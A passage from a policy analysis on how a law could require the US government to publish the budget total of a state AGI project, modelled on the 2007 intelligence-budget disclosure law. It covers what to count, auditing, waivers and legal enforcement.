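Year-to-year changes in the total reveal little about the NIP, but they would reveal more about a state AGI project if most of its money went to one input, such as computers. If the total rose from $60 billion to $90 billion and the project bought its computers at $47 billion per gigawatt, the extra money would let it build another 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts that year.

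The spending total can change without a matching change in the project's size. If the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity rose from $35 billion to $47 billion, the project would need 34 percent more money to build the same amount. Congress might also provide five years' money for a multiyear contract at once. The total would then jump in the first year and fall sharply in the second, even if the project grew steadily.

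### What would stay secret

Gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more calculations with the same amount. A project with one gigawatt of the latest chips could have more computing power than a rival with two gigawatts of old ones.

Algorithms matter as much as computing capacity, but the spending total would not reveal them. If the project's researchers found a way to train a model with half the usual computation, one gigawatt would do the work of two, and the budget would not change. Such a method is probably the secret a rival would most like to steal, because it can be copied without building anything.

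The total also would not show what the models could do. Officials might use most of the computers to train one very large model, or to run thousands of copies of an existing one on military planning. They might spend $48 billion on computing and still get a disappointing model.

The total would also hide how much the project spent on security. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the research organization RAND found that companies may be unable to protect their models from well-resourced states without government help. Models consist of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies the weights has the model. A $60 billion project would publish the same total whether it spent $6 billion or $600 million on guarding its weights. Withholding the security figure would help the project, because thieves could not tell how well protected it was, but voters would be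 worse off for not knowing.

Finally, a spending total would not show the project's purpose. The same computers can design drugs or find flaws in another country's power grid, and officials can switch from one to the other without asking Congress for more money. The program's name would give some indication, but the Genesis press releases show that a name can be a poor guide.

### Whether a published rise would alarm rivals

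Suppose the project's total did go from $60 billion to $90 billion. Opponents of publication could argue that releasing the figure would push China to race. Chinese leaders would see a 50 percent rise in spending on a project to build what many people regard as a decisive technology, and would not know whether the money was for weapons. If they believed that whoever got AGI first would keep a permanent advantage, they might match the increase as insurance, even if they doubted that AGI was close. Chinese officials who wanted bigger budgets could also cite the figure in their requests.

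American officials already reason this way. According to Riley, Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a race to AGI its first recommendation. A Chinese official would not have to be unusually hawkish to react the same way.

Supporters of publication can fairly reply that the commissioners called for a race without a published Chinese AGI budget. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* described their evidence as "threadbare". When facts are scarce, it is hard to refute people who expect the worst. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a few long-range missiles. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb, which Germany never came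 close to building.

Genesis shows how a spending figure could calm such fears. Without one, a foreign official who read that the US government was funding "Super Intelligence" across hundreds of projects might imagine a crash program. The $5 billion is less than 1 percent of what four companies were projected to invest in 2026. Even if agencies spent all of it on computing, at $44 billion per gigawatt they would get about 0.1 gigawatts.

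Whether a published total would reassure or alarm a rival depends on what the rival believed beforehand. A figure of $60 billion would reassure Chinese analysts who had guessed $150 billion and alarm them if they had guessed $20 billion. The biggest shock would probably come when the government first admitted that the project existed, with or without a number. After that, a rival that plans for the worst is more likely to guess too high than too low, so publishing the total seems somewhat more likely to reassure it than to alarm it.

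But the rival has to believe the number. Western governments distrusted the Soviet Union's official defense budget for decades, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure nearly four times as large as the one his government had been publishing. Because the United States hid the CIA's money, Chinese analysts would have reason to look for spending left out of the total. Correct information also does not always stop a race. The United States kept building missiles in large numbers after it learned that the missile gap was in its own favor.

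A total might be more useful if governments agreed to slow AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown to allow more time to evaluate new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Clayton rejected it. Under such a plan, each government could easily signal compliance by publishing a falling total. That would be weak evidence, because officials could move the work to another account or leave it to companies, whose own spending is about ten times the $60 billion in the example.

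## How a disclosure rule for a state AGI project could be written

The 2007 law made presidents publish by default a figure they had kept secret, and most of its parts would be useful in a rule for a state AGI project. The law itself would not stop officials from hiding such a project, because it covers only one budget program and one kind of money. The design below is analysis, not a published bill, apart from the existing laws and court rulings it refers to.

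### What carries over from the 2007 law

Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to publish the budget request and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to publish the appropriation, so it is clear who is responsible if either figure is missing. This works because the DNI manages the whole National Intelligence Program (NIP). An AGI project might draw on the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and each could publish its own share while nobody published the total. One official would have to collect the shares and be responsible for the total. The Treasury secretary is a reasonable choice, since the Treasury already publishes the government's accounts and would probably not be running the project.

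The law's deadline of 30 days after the fiscal year ends is realistic for an appropriation, because Congress has already fixed the amount. It takes longer to work out what a company spent or what borrowed computers were worth. A rule could keep the 30-day deadline for the appropriation and allow six months for everything else.

The 2007 law sets no consequence if the deadline passes without a figure. An AGI rule could automatically declassify the project's budget total on the due date unless the president has filed a waiver. Any official who had the number could then release it.

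Publishing both the request and the appropriation also makes sense for an AGI project. The request is riskier to publish because it comes out before the project has spent the money, but that timing also lets voters use it to influence Congress. The risk seems tolerable because a rival would gain only some months' notice of data centers that take much longer to build and that satellites can photograph. The rule should add a third figure, the amount the project spent, because Congress might provide five years' money at once.

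The waiver in the 2007 law needs the most rewriting, because it lets a president postpone disclosure indefinitely. A president who believed that the country was in a race to AGI could sincerely declare every year that disclosure would damage national security. A three-year limit would prevent such a president from postponing disclosure forever.

Even a public waiver would reveal a project that the government has not acknowledged. Congress did not face this problem in 2007, because everyone knew that the intelligence agencies existed. The president could instead notify congressional leaders in secret, with the same three-year limit. This would leave a loophole, since three years would have covered almost the whole Manhattan Project, which the Army set up in August 1942 and Truman announced in August 1945.

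### What the total should count

An appropriation is only one way for a government to pay for something. A complete total would also cover:

- loans to companies that build or run part of the project
- promises to buy computing or other services in later years
- computers that the government lets the project use without charge
- money that a private company spends under state direction

Adding these up would count some money twice. In an invented example, the government spends $12 billion of appropriated money on the project, including the first $4 billion of a five-year, $20 billion contract for computing. It also lends a company $20 billion for a data center, and the company spends the loan and $10 billion of its own money. The Energy Department lends the project supercomputers that would cost $3 billion to rent.

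| Invented example, in billions of dollars | Face value | Appropriation needed this year | Resources used this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Five-year computing contract | 20 | included above | included above |
| Loan to the company | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Company's spending | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Energy Department's computers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 85 | 13 | 45 |

The loan needs an appropriation of only $1 billion because the federal budget records a loan at its expected long-term cost to the government, which the example puts at 5 percent of the amount lent. Under a law modeled on the one from 2007, the government would therefore publish a total of $13 billion for a project that used $45 billion. The $45 billion is the best single figure to publish. The government should separately publish the outstanding loan and its future commitments, which here are the $16 billion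 still to pay on the contract.

"State direction" is the hardest term to define. One workable test is whether officials can decide what a company trains or who may use the result. Ordinary regulation would not meet this test, and neither would the voluntary accord that several AI companies' leaders signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of their work, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). If the definition included every company whose work the government reviews, the total would cover much of the AI industry and reveal little about the government's own project.

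Outsiders may also be unable to tell how much control officials have. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a suit in which a nonprofit accuses the Trump administration of withholding information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models. If officials can give orders informally, a test based only on written contracts will miss some projects it is meant to cover.

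The government has some experience tracking money by subject rather than by agency. The National Counterterrorism Center produces an annual report comparing intelligence and other resources with the country's counterterrorism goals. In 2019 Congress acknowledged "the difficulty of compiling and releasing" comprehensive information of this kind, according to a note in the U.S. Code. It still urged the government to publish as much as possible, and suggested releasing a redacted version of the previous year's report.

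### Why placement matters

Where the project sits in the budget matters as much as how spending is defined. Suppose the president had requested $50 billion for an AGI project in fiscal year 2027, on top of the actual requests.

| Where the $50 billion is | NIP request | Military Intelligence Program (MIP) request |
|---|---|---|
| No project | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion |
| In the NIP | $131.9 billion (up 61%) | $50.0 billion |
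| In the MIP | $81.9 billion | $100.0 billion (up 100%) |
| In another department's budget | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion |
| On a company's books | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion |

A 61 percent jump in the NIP would be obvious, but the public would see the MIP double only if the Department of War chose to publish the total. In the last two rows, neither total would change.

An AGI rule therefore has to cover the project wherever officials put the money, and it has to require a separate figure. That figure would also keep the NIP total useful, because readers could subtract the project's $50 billion from the $131.9 billion total and see that spending on the rest of national intelligence had not grown.

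### A project that a private laboratory mostly pays for

Suppose a laboratory spends $45 billion a year on an AGI project, the government adds $5 billion, and officials decide what the laboratory trains. If the rule covered only appropriations, the public would see $5 billion, a tenth of the project's total spending. If it covered all spending under state direction, the public would see the full $50 billion.

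The laboratory would probably object, because anyone could subtract one published figure from the other and learn what it had spent. Publishing the larger figure two years late would make it less useful to competitors. If several laboratories took part, readers would learn only their combined spending.

Delay cannot make up for a narrow definition. If the rule counted only government money, the total over three years would be $15 billion, a tenth of the $150 billion the project had used.

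### A project that moves into a special access program

Suppose the government publishes a total of $50 billion for the first year, then moves $20 billion of the work into a highly restricted special access program. If the law applied only to a named budget program, the published total would fall to $30 billion, and the public would think spending had been cut.

If the law applied to any work that met its definition, the total would stay at $50 billion. Officials can include the cost of secret work in a total without describing the work, as they already do for the NIP. The president could still use the waiver, but the public would then see that no total had been published, which is less misleading than publishing a false one.

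A later correction would repair some of the damage done by the narrower law. If the government published $50 billion, $30 billion and $30 billion for the three years, a total of $110 billion, auditors could later publish the true total of $150 billion. Readers would learn that $40 billion had gone into secret work. Officials would dislike that, but the correction would reveal only a sum for past years, without describing the work. Auditors could make the correction only if they knew that the special access program existed and could see its accounts.

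### A project whose budget triples

Publication is riskiest when the total suddenly triples. If it rose from $20 billion to $60 billion, foreign analysts would know that the project had probably begun a very large expansion of its computing.

The nearest real example is the 49 percent jump in the MIP request for 2027, which the Department of War judged safe to publish. If the AGI project were part of the NIP, with no separate total, its extra $40 billion would also raise the $81.9 billion request by 49 percent. Analysts would notice the increase but have to guess at the cause. Including the project in a larger total therefore hides its growth from rivals and voters equally, and better than a separate figure would.

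Publishing multi-year totals can also obscure the increase, but only if the periods do not overlap. In the table's example, the project spends $20 billion a year for three years, then $60 billion a year for the next three.

| Invented project, in billions of dollars | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual total | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total for the latest three years, published annually | 60 | 100 | 140 | 180 |
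| Three-year total, published every third year | 60 | – | – | 180 |

In the middle row, spending appears to rise by 67 percent in year 4 instead of 200 percent. But an analyst who knows that the project spent $20 billion in year 1 can work out that it spent $60 billion in year 4, because the three-year total rose by $40 billion when year 4 replaced year 1.

The bottom row conceals when the tripling happened, and rivals would learn of it about two years late. Voters would also learn late, and they might elect a new House of Representatives in the meantime without knowing that the project had tripled. An annual total, with a waiver for any year in which the president can give a specific reason for delay, seems better than delaying disclosure every time.

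### Certifying and auditing the figure

The Treasury secretary could not personally check the amounts, so the head of the project and the chief financial officer of each participating department and company should each certify their own part of the total. US law already requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify their accounts. Anyone who signed could not later blame whoever compiled the figures, though the figures could still be wrong.

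The obvious auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and is led by the Comptroller General. But if the project were inside an intelligence agency, the DNI would have considerable influence over the audit, because section 3308 of the same title of the U.S. Code requires the DNI to write the directive on GAO's access to the intelligence community's information. The DNI must consult the Comptroller General and send Congress the directive with any comments from the Comptroller General, but needs neither's approval. A law on AGI spending should directly give GAO access to the project's accounts, including those in special access programs.

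GAO also has to keep what it learns from an intelligence agency as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for unauthorized disclosure as the agency's staff. If the Treasury secretary published a false total, GAO might know the right one and be unable to release it. The law would have to state that GAO may publish a corrected total, without details.

Even then, GAO would need to know where to look. In January 2020, GAO found that the president's budget office, OMB, had unlawfully kept the Defense Department from using about $214 million in security assistance for Ukraine. GAO made that finding after a whistleblower's complaint, according to Public Citizen's *Brief for Appellees* (2026).

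### Who could sue

William Richardson lost his 1974 case over the CIA's accounts because the Supreme Court thought any citizen could have made the same complaint. A plaintiff has a better chance when a statute specifically requires the government to publish the information, as a recent dispute over budget records shows.

In 2022 Congress required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to post its apportionments online within two business days. An apportionment is a binding decision that lets an agency spend part of its appropriation. OMB ran the database for almost three years and took it down in March 2025. OMB's director, Russell Vought, told Congress that the disclosures "may pose a danger to national security and foreign policy".

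Two nonprofit groups sued, and Public Citizen's lawyers represent one of them. A federal district court ruled in their favor that July. In August the D.C. Circuit (2025) refused to suspend the ruling during OMB's appeal and gave the government until August 15 to restore the database.

The district court required the groups to show that a statute, as they read it, entitled them to the information, and that losing it caused them the kind of harm Congress had wanted to prevent. Both groups met this test because they used the records to monitor spending. One of them, Protect Democracy, had also spent ten months building a searchable website that depended on the database, and the court counted the lost value of that investment as a separate injury. By the same reasoning, a watchdog group that regularly used the AGI total could probably sue if the government didn't publish it. Congress could remove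 most of the doubt by writing a right to sue into the law.

The executive branch already has a constitutional argument that it could use against such a law. In a letter to Congress about the database, the Justice Department argued that the 2022 requirement is unconstitutional, and OMB had concluded that it infringes on the president's authority to withhold privileged information. The district court rejected the constitutional argument, and two of the appeals judges thought that it would probably fail. But the D.C. Circuit was still considering the appeal in August 2026, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Office of Management*. A final ruling for OMB could weaken any AGI disclosure law that Congress later passed.

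The groups' victory was also slow and incomplete. The database was offline for nearly five months. Public Citizen says that after restoring it, OMB often put the substance of its decisions in separate "spend plans" and did not publish everything that the law required. An official could likewise publish an AGI total on time but leave half of the project's spending in an unpublished annex. A court can order the government to publish a missing figure, but a judge would find it much harder to tell whether a published figure was complete.

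As a quicker remedy, Congress could let the project spend only three-quarters of its appropriation until the total is published. This would put significant pressure on a project that the government paid for. It would put little pressure on the project for which the laboratory provided $45 billion of the $50 billion, because Congress would withhold only $1.25 billion, or 2.5 percent of the project's money.

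### The DNI's second job

Jay Clayton, the DNI, has also held the White House's AI portfolio since October 2026 as head of the Super Intelligence Force. Trump said the force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to NPR. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the appointment also put Clayton in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and economic policy.

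Someone with that job might want an AGI project's total to look small, to avoid alarming rivals or taxpayers, or large, to show commitment. There is no evidence that Clayton has altered any figure, and the task force does not run an AGI project. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

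The two roles conflict very little over the NIP total, because Congress sets that amount and members who have read the classified figures could spot a false one. An AGI total would depend much more on judgment. An official could lower it by $45 billion, without publishing anything plainly untrue, by deciding that a laboratory was not quite under state direction.

Giving the task to the Pentagon would not necessarily solve this, since Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also on the task force. The arrangement also may not last. The previous AI czar, David Sacks, who stepped down earlier in 2026, was an investor with no intelligence post. A law should therefore bar anyone who directs the project or the president's AI policy from being responsible for publishing the project's total, whatever other office that person holds. The DNI could still advise the president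 on whether a waiver was justified. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired, applies a similar principle by requiring listed companies to publish accounts that outside auditors have checked.

### Whether a total gives false assurance

Critics could object that a published total would make a dangerous project look supervised. Voters might see an official number each year and assume someone had also checked whether the models were safe, although a project can account for all its spending and still lose control of its models.

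This is a good reason not to present the total as a safety measure, but a weaker reason to withhold it, because secrecy would not make anyone check the models. Voters who did not know whether the project cost $5 billion or $50 billion would also find it harder to judge how much supervision the project needed.

The objection is stronger against a total that leaves out most of the project. A reader who sees no figure knows that something is missing, but one who sees $5 billion for a $50 billion project may stop asking about the rest. If Congress can agree to publish only the appropriation, it should at least require the government to state next to the figure that it excludes loans, borrowed computers and company spending.
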